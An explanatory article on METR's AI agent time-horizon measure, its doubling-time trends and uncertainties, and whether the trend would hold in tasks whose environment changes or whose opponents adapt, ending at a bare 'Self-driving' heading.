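# Do AI agents' time-horizon trends hold in environments that change and adapt?

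## What is a time horizon, and what does the trend show?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a job in many steps. An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long they would take a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the time horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later measurements show a faster pace.

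Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* likened it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, extrapolated the trend to project that AI would have even odds of success on month-long tasks (167 working hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. But METR's tasks mostly stay the same while the agent works on them, whereas in a lot of paid work the conditions change. Prices move, customers change their minds, and attackers look for ways around new defences. Whether the trend holds in such settings is a separate question from whether it is real, and the measurement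 has to be considered first.

### From stopwatch to curve

The method starts with a collection of tasks, each scored by a program and paired with the time it takes a person. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were short tasks that take between one and thirty seconds, 97 were tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about thirty hours, and seven were research-engineering problems that take roughly eight hours each. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a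 graphics chip takes eight hours.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which keeps one very slow success from dominating the average. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite of January 2026 and used an expert's estimate instead. The agents then attempt each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

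For each agent METR fits a logistic curve to these results: an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. METR's note of March 2026 on modelling choices gives the formula, which (with natural logarithms) comes to

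$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human a time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The fit supplies the other two numbers. One is $h$, the task length at which the chance is exactly one half, which is the 50% time horizon. The other is $\beta$, the steepness of the fall. Solving for the task length at any other success rate $q$ gives

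$$T_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An imaginary agent with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 1 has a 50% horizon of four hours. On a one-hour task, $t/h$ is a quarter and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%, so the agent's 80% horizon is one hour. On a sixteen-hour task, the chance of success is 1/5, or 20%. If the curve were shallower, with $\beta$ = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to fifteen minutes. The horizon shrinks sharply at higher reliability levels even on the steeper curve, where the 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86.

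This fit does not use release dates. METR adds them afterwards, when it plots each model's horizon against its release date, so the method does not build in exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the analysis but do not dispute the empirical finding of exponential growth. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on the 2025 data, and both fitted much worse than an exponential.

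### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining many small, separate jobs does not make a longer task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among a thousand workers. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

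Succeeding "half the time" is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives it a particular two-hour job will therefore often get consistent success or consistent failure over repeated attempts, but may not know in advance which to expect.

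An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of a professional's work, partly because the human times are for people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks are better defined than most work, with full specifications and results that a program can score.

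### Three versions of the trend

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models from 2019 to early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best of them, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months, and growth may have sped up in 2024. When more models from 2025 were added, the doubling time on the same task suite was 196 days (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), or about six and a half months, which METR still rounds to seven.

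By then the suite was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. For the whole period since 2019, METR filled in its old estimates for the early models it had not retested and again got a doubling time of 196 days. Only the trend line that starts in 2023 is steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days, which is the source of the "about four months" figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mistakenly attaches that figure to the original plot.

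The doubling time fell from seven months to four partly because progress accelerated, since later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both task suites. The fall is also partly due to the change of suite. From 2023 on, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite, compared with four months on the new one. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

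The third version came out on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on capabilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks far longer than any in the old suite. It also added some judgment-heavy tasks, on which models did worse. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a human about a work week.

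| Suite | Models since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (170 tasks) | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| March 2025 (170 tasks) | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | 2019, early models carried over | 196 days | not given | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
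| Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | not given | about 3.6 months | not given | 10-fold |

Faisal gives no interval for the November figures, but they can be roughly checked against earlier growth rates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. After a year, that would grow to about 37 hours, close to a work week, if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 19 hours at the old rate of every 196 days. The faster rate comes closer to the November figures, though this is weak evidence because the comparison spans two different suites. It also comes closer than the January forecast Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which put the best horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra, who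 now works at METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### How firm the numbers are

The estimates are least reliable for the longest time horizons. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 its task suite had few. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the suite's 31 longest tasks. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The longer tasks in the November update address the shortage, but Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

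Estimated time horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's March 2026 note describes a mistake in the fitting, a penalty term that slightly flattened every curve. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January doubling times predate this correction. Because the horizons of older models changed less, the corrected trend should be slightly less steep. The note describes many other effects of this kind.

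 Shifts of between ten and forty percent turn up throughout it.

The oddest case involves easy tasks. Agents now and then fail a task that ought to be trivial, and the logistic curve, which expects almost no failures there, has to flatten itself to fit them. METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed everything under 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public takes Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems on which it did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

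The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimated times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. One correction lowers these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. Even so, METR finds that reasonable choices in the analysis generally give results within its published intervals. It regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

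Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. They estimated the shape of this relation from the data and found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the measured acceleration could come from there. It is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, because horizons kept growing quickly beyond the flat stretch. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every four months.

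The doubling time is far less sensitive to uncertainty in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

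On a log scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the 131-day rate it shifts the date of any milestone by about five months. An error changes the doubling time only if that factor grows or shrinks along the line. ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind. If METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the slope would be wrong. This can't be tested with the public data.

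### Tasks that stand still and tasks that don't

All of these measurements come from task suites that are mostly static. In a static task, the environment changes only through the worker's own actions. Assembling a flat-pack bookcase is static because the parts stay where they are until the person assembling it moves them.

A nonstationary task has conditions that change during the work, whatever the worker does. Drying laundry outdoors on a showery day is an example. The worker can't affect the rain, but a plan that was right at nine o'clock may be wrong by eleven, so the worker has to keep checking whether it still holds.

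In a co-adapting task, other actors change their behaviour in response to the worker's. Haggling over a used car is an example. An eager first offer makes the seller hold firm, and if a buyer uses the same opening line at every dealership, the dealers may start to expect it. Doing the laundry is mostly a matter of watching more closely, but that helps the car buyer only a little, because each move changes the problem the buyer has to solve next.

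Timing people works best for the bookcase. If ten people assemble the same model on ten different days, their average time tells us how long that model takes to assemble. For the laundry, the time depends on the day, and for the car, it depends on the seller, including what the seller has learned from earlier buyers.

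## What would it mean for the trend to hold when the environment changes?

Suppose a research group built a second task suite in which conditions change during the work, and plotted the best models' time horizons on it alongside METR's. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each doubling covers the same distance, METR's exponential trend is a straight line whose slope is set by the doubling time. The line for the changing tasks would probably be lower. Its path over time matters more for forecasting than its starting height.

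If the lower line is parallel to METR's, there is a *level gap*. The horizon is shorter by a constant factor when conditions change, but both horizons double equally fast. Every milestone arrives late by the same amount of time, so the trend is still a good guide. If the lower line is straight but less steep, there is a *growth gap*. The doubling time is longer, so the factor between the two horizons grows every year, and a forecast that is slightly too early for next year will be far too early for the end of the decade. If the lower line rises at first and then flattens, there is a *ceiling*. After some date, better performance on static tasks adds almost nothing to the horizon in changing conditions.

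METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) contains real examples of a level gap and a growth gap, but they are between different kinds of work, not between static and changing versions of the same work. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, compared with about every four months for software tasks. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons grows sixteen-fold every 20 months.

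Both gaps could have causes other than a changing environment. In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% of the sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with changing conditions. Driving involves other people who react, but Tesla's software is also a different kind of system from a language-model agent. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it did not know whether time horizons on real work differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate.

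A ceiling on time horizons would be hard to detect in advance. METR doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to its trend, partly because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis, four growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

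### The half-life model

Whether to expect a level gap, a growth gap or a ceiling depends on why agents fail at long tasks. The simplest account comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. A long task is a chain of steps, any one of which can sink the attempt, and the agent runs the same risk in every minute of it. That risk is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an agent which has not yet failed makes a fatal error. With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ and the 50% horizon are

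$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

An agent with a constant hazard of 1% per hour of human work has a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. The horizon works like a half-life, so the agent has a 25% chance of completing a task twice that long. Halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate, which would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace.

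Ord compared these exponential curves with METR's results for six agents by eye, without a formal test. They fitted better than METR's logistic curve for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the exponential model, an 80% horizon should also be 32% of the 50% horizon. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 25%, which is within the noise, but Kwa and colleagues found an average of roughly a fifth, which is further off. The model fits the human testers even less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard they should have succeeded about 6% of the time at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

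Those misses suggest that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant when $k$ = 1, rises during the task when $k$ is above 1, and falls when $k$ is below 1, so an agent that has survived the first hours is then less likely to fail in the next one. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a longer time scale but much the same $k$. Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because $k$ was so consistently below 1.

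But the Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's logistic curve, since each fit better for seven models. The two curves are nearly the same around a 50% success rate but diverge at very high and very low success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

Ord had also raised a more basic problem in a 2025 footnote. A suite that mixes easy and hard tasks can appear to have a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall during any single task. Suppose an agent's hazard is 1 per hour on half the tasks and 0.1 per hour on the other half, and never changes during a task. Its average success rate is about 64% on one-hour tasks and 18% on ten-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 64% at one hour would give only 1% at ten. The mixed suite's ten-hour rate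 is higher because the easy tasks raise the average.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic horizon curve with a steepness $\beta$ below 1, such as one with the average of about 0.86 in METR's original data, is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no significant support for a falling hazard, while the estimates for most of the leading models suggested a rising one. This indication of a rising hazard disappears on Time Horizon 1.1 when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times.

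Both findings also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to 48 steps. If agents' tasks behave the same way, we can't infer from METR's results how the hazard changes within a task.

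Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, scored agents at each step of synthetic tasks, mostly using older or small models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with length roughly as a constant hazard predicts. But average accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the agents rarely recovered from a mistake. More runs had already gone wrong by the last third, so the average would fall even if an agent still on track faced the same risk at every step.

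A constant hazard is therefore a convenient approximation, and nobody knows the direction of its error. It is good enough for examining the effect of a changing environment, provided the answer doesn't depend on the exact shape of the hazard.

### Adding change to the model

The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has fitted to data. Suppose that the environment changes at random moments, at an average rate of $r$ changes per hour, and that each change has a probability $f$ of being fatal because the agent misses it or responds wrongly. Suppose too, for the moment, that the agent works at human speed. Fatal changes then arrive at a rate of $r \cdot f$ per hour. To finish the job the agent has to avoid both its own fatal errors and the fatal changes, so the two hazards add up:

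$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda + r f}$$

An agent with a horizon of 40 hours in a static environment has a hazard of about 0.017 per hour. If the environment changes once every 8 hours and one change in ten is fatal, the hazard rises by 0.0125 per hour and the horizon falls to about 23 hours.

At the 131-day rate, the static horizon would double four times, to 640 hours, in about 17 months. The outcome depends almost entirely on how much $f$ changes in that time.

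| Static horizon | $f$ stays at 10% | $f$ halves with every second static doubling | $f$ halves with every static doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23 hours | 23 hours | 23 hours |
| 80 hours | 33 hours | 40 hours | 46 hours |
| 160 hours | 41 hours | 66 hours | 93 hours |
| 320 hours | 47 hours | 105 hours | 186 hours |
| 640 hours | 51 hours | 165 hours | 372 hours |
| Pattern | Ceiling | Growth gap | Level gap |

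If $f$ stays at 10%, the horizon rises slowly to 51 hours and can never exceed about 55 hours ($\ln 2 / 0.0125$), because even an agent that made no errors of its own would meet a fatal change every 80 hours on average. If $f$ halves each time the agent's own hazard halves, the horizon reaches about 372 hours. It stays 1.7 times shorter than the static horizon throughout, so the trend holds, but at a lower level. In the middle column, the doubling time in the changing environment approaches twice the static one.

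Whether the trend holds therefore depends mainly on whether the things that make models better at static tasks also make them better at noticing and handling change. A model that checks its work more carefully might catch a changed price as readily as a bug, but training on static tasks may not teach it to check whether a fact from an hour ago is still true.

By the same arithmetic, a ceiling is hard to detect with short tasks. With $f$ fixed at 10%, an agent with a static horizon of one hour has a horizon of 59 minutes in the changing environment, and one with a static horizon of four hours has 3 hours 44 minutes. A researcher who compared the two settings while agents were at that level would have found almost no gap and nearly equal doubling times. The ceiling has a large effect only when tasks are long enough for a fatal change to be likely.

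A hazard rate that falls over time doesn't help the agent either. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 for the agent's own errors, the first column would start at 19 hours instead of 23 and reach 44 instead of 51. The ceiling would remain at 55 hours because it depends only on the environment.

### When opponents respond, and when the agent is fast

So far, changes in the environment have not depended on the agent. Opponents respond to the agent, and they can raise $r$ by changing tactics more often or raise $f$ by choosing the changes that this agent handles worst. In the example, the agent's own hazard has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value by the time the static horizon reaches 640 hours. Opponents can still hold the agent's horizon at 23 hours by raising $r \cdot f$ only 2.3-fold. They could change tactics every three and a half hours instead of every eight, or make 23% of changes fatal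 instead of 10%.

The opponents can improve much less than the agent because they only have to add back as much hazard as the agent has removed from its own work. If $r \cdot f$ instead doubled each time the static horizon doubled, the horizon would shrink to about three and a half hours. The horizon could therefore stay flat or fall even while the underlying models improved very rapidly.

Agents usually work several times faster than people, so their environment has less time to change during a task. The time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, but the number of changes an agent meets depends mostly on how long the agent takes. An agent five times as fast as a person finishes a job that takes the person 40 hours in eight, and meets a fifth as many changes on average. METR attributes this speed largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write in one go what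 a person builds up by trial and error.

In the formula, a speed advantage of $v$ divides $r$ by $v$. With $v$ = 5, the horizon in the example starts at 35 hours instead of 23 and reaches 193 instead of 51 after four static doublings, even if $f$ never improves. The ceiling rises fivefold, to about 277 hours, but it remains unless agents keep getting faster relative to people. Speed also helps less in some jobs than in others. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has to wait for the supplier's reply, and the market can move in the meantime. An automated opponent may respond to each of the agent's actions as it happens, so a faster agent would only face the responses sooner.

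### Timing a task that keeps changing

All of this assumes that a changing task has a definite length in human time, which is doubtful for haggling over a car. Suppose half of all sellers settle within 20 minutes and the other half hold out for three hours. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is one hour. An agent that succeeds with every quick seller and fails with every stubborn one succeeds half the time on this "one-hour task". If most sellers have become stubborn a year later, the same agent will do worse, and a new group of human testers will need closer to three hours. Both the success rate and the length of the task will have changed, even though the instructions and the agent are the same.

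Excluding failed attempts from human times makes the problem worse. METR (2026) excludes them because its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. In a changing task, however, people may fail because conditions were bad, so leaving those attempts out makes the task look shorter than it is. One possible remedy, which METR used in its comparison across domains, is to estimate how much human time it takes, on average, until somebody succeeds. People completed 72% of the tasks in the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, so METR multiplied the benchmark's human times by 1.38.

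For a nonstationary task, researchers can also record one sequence of conditions and replay it to every person and agent, since the conditions don't depend on what the participant does. If the recording plays in real time, a fast agent keeps its advantage because it finishes before much of the recording has run. Replay doesn't work for a co-adapting task, where the opponent's next move depends on the player's last one. A scripted opponent would follow the same rules for everyone, but it wouldn't learn from one attempt to the next. A real opponent does, so the tenth tester may face a harder task than the first.

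Some jobs, such as running a shop or defending a network, have no completion time. METR acknowledges that very long horizons are ill-defined even for projects that end. None of its tasks involves going back and forth with a human, so there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback along the way.

### What to measure instead

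One substitute is the time until a person first has to intervene. METR estimated this for Tesla's software from drivers' records of the average distance between disengagements, when the automated driving stops and the human takes over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because at a constant failure rate the half-life is that fraction of the average time to failure. An average of ten hours between interventions would thus give a 50% horizon of about seven hours.

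The measure works in real conditions and needs no separate group of human testers. Selection can bias it, since drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. Interventions also differ in how much work they take. METR warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that each take more human labour to fix.

Profit over time is a suitable measure for jobs that never finish. Earnings can also be informative when a task's length or price doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed, and METR suggested tracking the model's earnings instead of computing a horizon. But profit doesn't convert naturally into hours of human work, and it depends on demand and rivals as well as skill.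 Rising profit is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless a person or an older model runs the same kind of business over the same weeks for comparison.

When an agent competes against opponents, the natural measure of its performance is its win rate. But its win rate against current rivals can stay at 50% for years while both sides improve enormously, which evolutionary biologists call the Red Queen effect. Researchers can instead compare successive agents by testing each one against the same frozen opponent, such as a copy of the best network defence from January 2026.

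Results against a frozen opponent can also be misleading. Simione and Nolfi (2019), who study competitors that evolve against each other, distinguish progress against current, earlier and new competitors. Success against one group doesn't guarantee success against the others. In most earlier experiments of this kind, the competitors ended up repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. An agent that beats this year's opponents may therefore lose to those from three years ago, so a sound test needs opponents from several dates, as well as some that the agent's developers have never seen.

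## Do the trend's own data show a penalty for messy or changing tasks?

METR anticipated the objection that its tasks are tidier than real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revision of METR's original paper that adds newer models, scores tasks for messiness and compares agents' progress on the tidier and messier ones. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast, so messiness does not seem to slow the trend. But messiness covers much more than change, and few of METR's tasks change while the agent works.

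### Sixteen kinds of mess

Two METR contractors and a researcher checked the tasks that take people a minute or more for 16 features. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. METR chose features it expected to be common in real work and to give agents trouble.

Three of them make mistakes hard to recover from: a limited resource that the agent can't replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses; a starting state that is hard to restore; and a fair chance that a weaker human worker would do irreversible damage in the first half of the job. Four concern how the work is judged. A person may have to do the scoring, the instructions may leave out some of the criteria, the agent may have no ready way to check its answer, or the result may have to be useful in ways that the instructions don't spell out. METR's example of the last is a small language model that meets every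 stated target but takes a minute to produce each word fragment. Two more cover tasks in which the agent has to modify itself or its tools, and tasks in which it has to improve its own general ability. The others are that the task comes from real life, that the agent has to seek out information, and that an unusual constraint makes a routine job hard.

That leaves four features that concern change or other actors:

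- **Dynamic environment.** The surroundings change in ways that matter to success even if the agent does nothing. This is nearly the definition of a nonstationary task.
- **Difficult counterfactuals.** The agent can't easily tell whether its own action or something else caused an effect. METR imagines an agent tuning a network of computers that sometimes slows down and fails for unrelated reasons, so that a failure just after a change may or may not be the agent's fault.
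- **Real-time coordination.** The agent has to work with other agents or services as things happen, or run several live processes at once.
- **Exploitation of weak play.** The agent competes against agents or programs that actively take advantage of its mistakes. This comes closest to a co-adapting task, although a program can exploit mistakes without learning anything from one attempt to the next.

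### The size of the penalty

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points below what the task's length alone would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained. Given the typical steepness of METR's curves, a drop from 50% to 42% success is equivalent to making an average task about 1.5 times as long. Another appendix defines the same quantity as a proportion instead of a difference in points, which would make the factor about 1.2. At the 131-day doubling rate, the factor of 1.5 equals about ten weeks of progress per point of messiness. On a research paper, which is 6 to 12 points messier than the average task, agents would lag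 by between one year and a little over two, but this estimate extends a linear relationship far beyond the messiest task METR had.

METR warns that it probably overestimates the penalty, since it chose the features partly because current models struggled with them. For the same reason, it expects the adjustment to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the suite has very few that are both short and messy, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate.

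Intuition about what makes a task hard for an agent can be wrong, as a small METR experiment shows. The original task asks for a fact from "the AR report", which is somewhere in a collection of nested folders. METR made a messier version by naming the folders with random numbers, giving the files names like "final", and removing the report's name from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. METR ran only about a hundred attempts on variants of this one task, but the result suggests that a feature that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for an agent. That could also be true of a changing environment.

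### Parallel progress

Success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier group. METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had levelled off.

Results that look parallel could still include a modest gap in growth, however, because equal gains in percentage points don't have to mean equal doubling times. Suppose agents' success rate rose from 50% to 90% on the tidier tasks and from 20% to 60% on the messier ones. On METR's usual curve, their horizon would have doubled 3.7 times in those 28 months on the tidier tasks and 3.0 times on the messier ones, or once every 7.6 and 9.4 months.

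The comparison would have been even less likely to reveal a ceiling, because the best model in the revised paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of only about 110 minutes. In the earlier illustration of an environment with occasional fatal changes, an agent's one-hour horizon shrank by only a minute. Either a level gap or a ceiling at 55 hours would produce parallel progress on tasks of under an hour.

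The records of failed attempts give some independent reason to expect progress to carry over to changing tasks. METR sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. Dropping a failing plan is a skill that agents also need when a good plan goes out of date. But half of o1's failures came from giving up early, often before it had looked at all the relevant material, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. METR also noticed that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information, and an agent that doesn't look may miss a change such as a new price.

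### How few of the tasks change

The appendix that defines the 16 features gives no count of the tasks that had each one, but other parts of the work show that the numbers for change and competition must be small. Kwa and colleagues wrote in the original version that their environments typically "do not significantly change unless directly acted upon by the agent", that no task involved interaction with other autonomous agents, and that very few tasks penalized a single mistake. Five tasks come closest to having an opponent, because they involve writing code robust to an adversary. METR lists these separately from the main collection that it rated for messiness, so the comparison may not have included them.

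A task can reach the top score of 8 without any of the four features that concern change or other actors, because there are 12 others. The messier group may therefore consist mostly of tasks with vague criteria and no answer key. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of its tasks had a changing environment, and that agents made no progress on those while gaining 40 points on the rest. The group would have gained 36 points overall. METR designed these checks to catch large differences in trend, and a four-point gap between two small groups of tasks would be weak evidence of any difference.

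### Nine other benchmarks

METR's July 2025 study of other domains used mostly published scores from nine benchmarks that allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take people. For benchmarks with results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Where only an overall score existed, it assumed the average steepness from its own suite, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and solved for the horizon that would produce the score.

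Some of the human times are rough estimates. For one set of competition maths problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a coding benchmark, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, the typical times he remembered from practising for job interviews. METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

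AI agents had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, maths contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Growth was among the fastest on a mock version of the AIME, an American maths contest, where the horizon doubled about every three months. Horizons were far shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface, but they grew at a similar rate.

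The time-horizon method failed on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a decline so small that its calculated horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. A time horizon is meaningful only where longer tasks bring more chances to fail. A changing environment should strengthen the link between task length and failure, since a longer task leaves more time for something to change.

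None of these benchmarks includes people who react to the agent, so their similar growth rates are weak evidence of how fast agents improve at tasks where they and other people adapt to each other. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It adds that people may choose to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would bias the sample towards fast growth.

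### Self-driving

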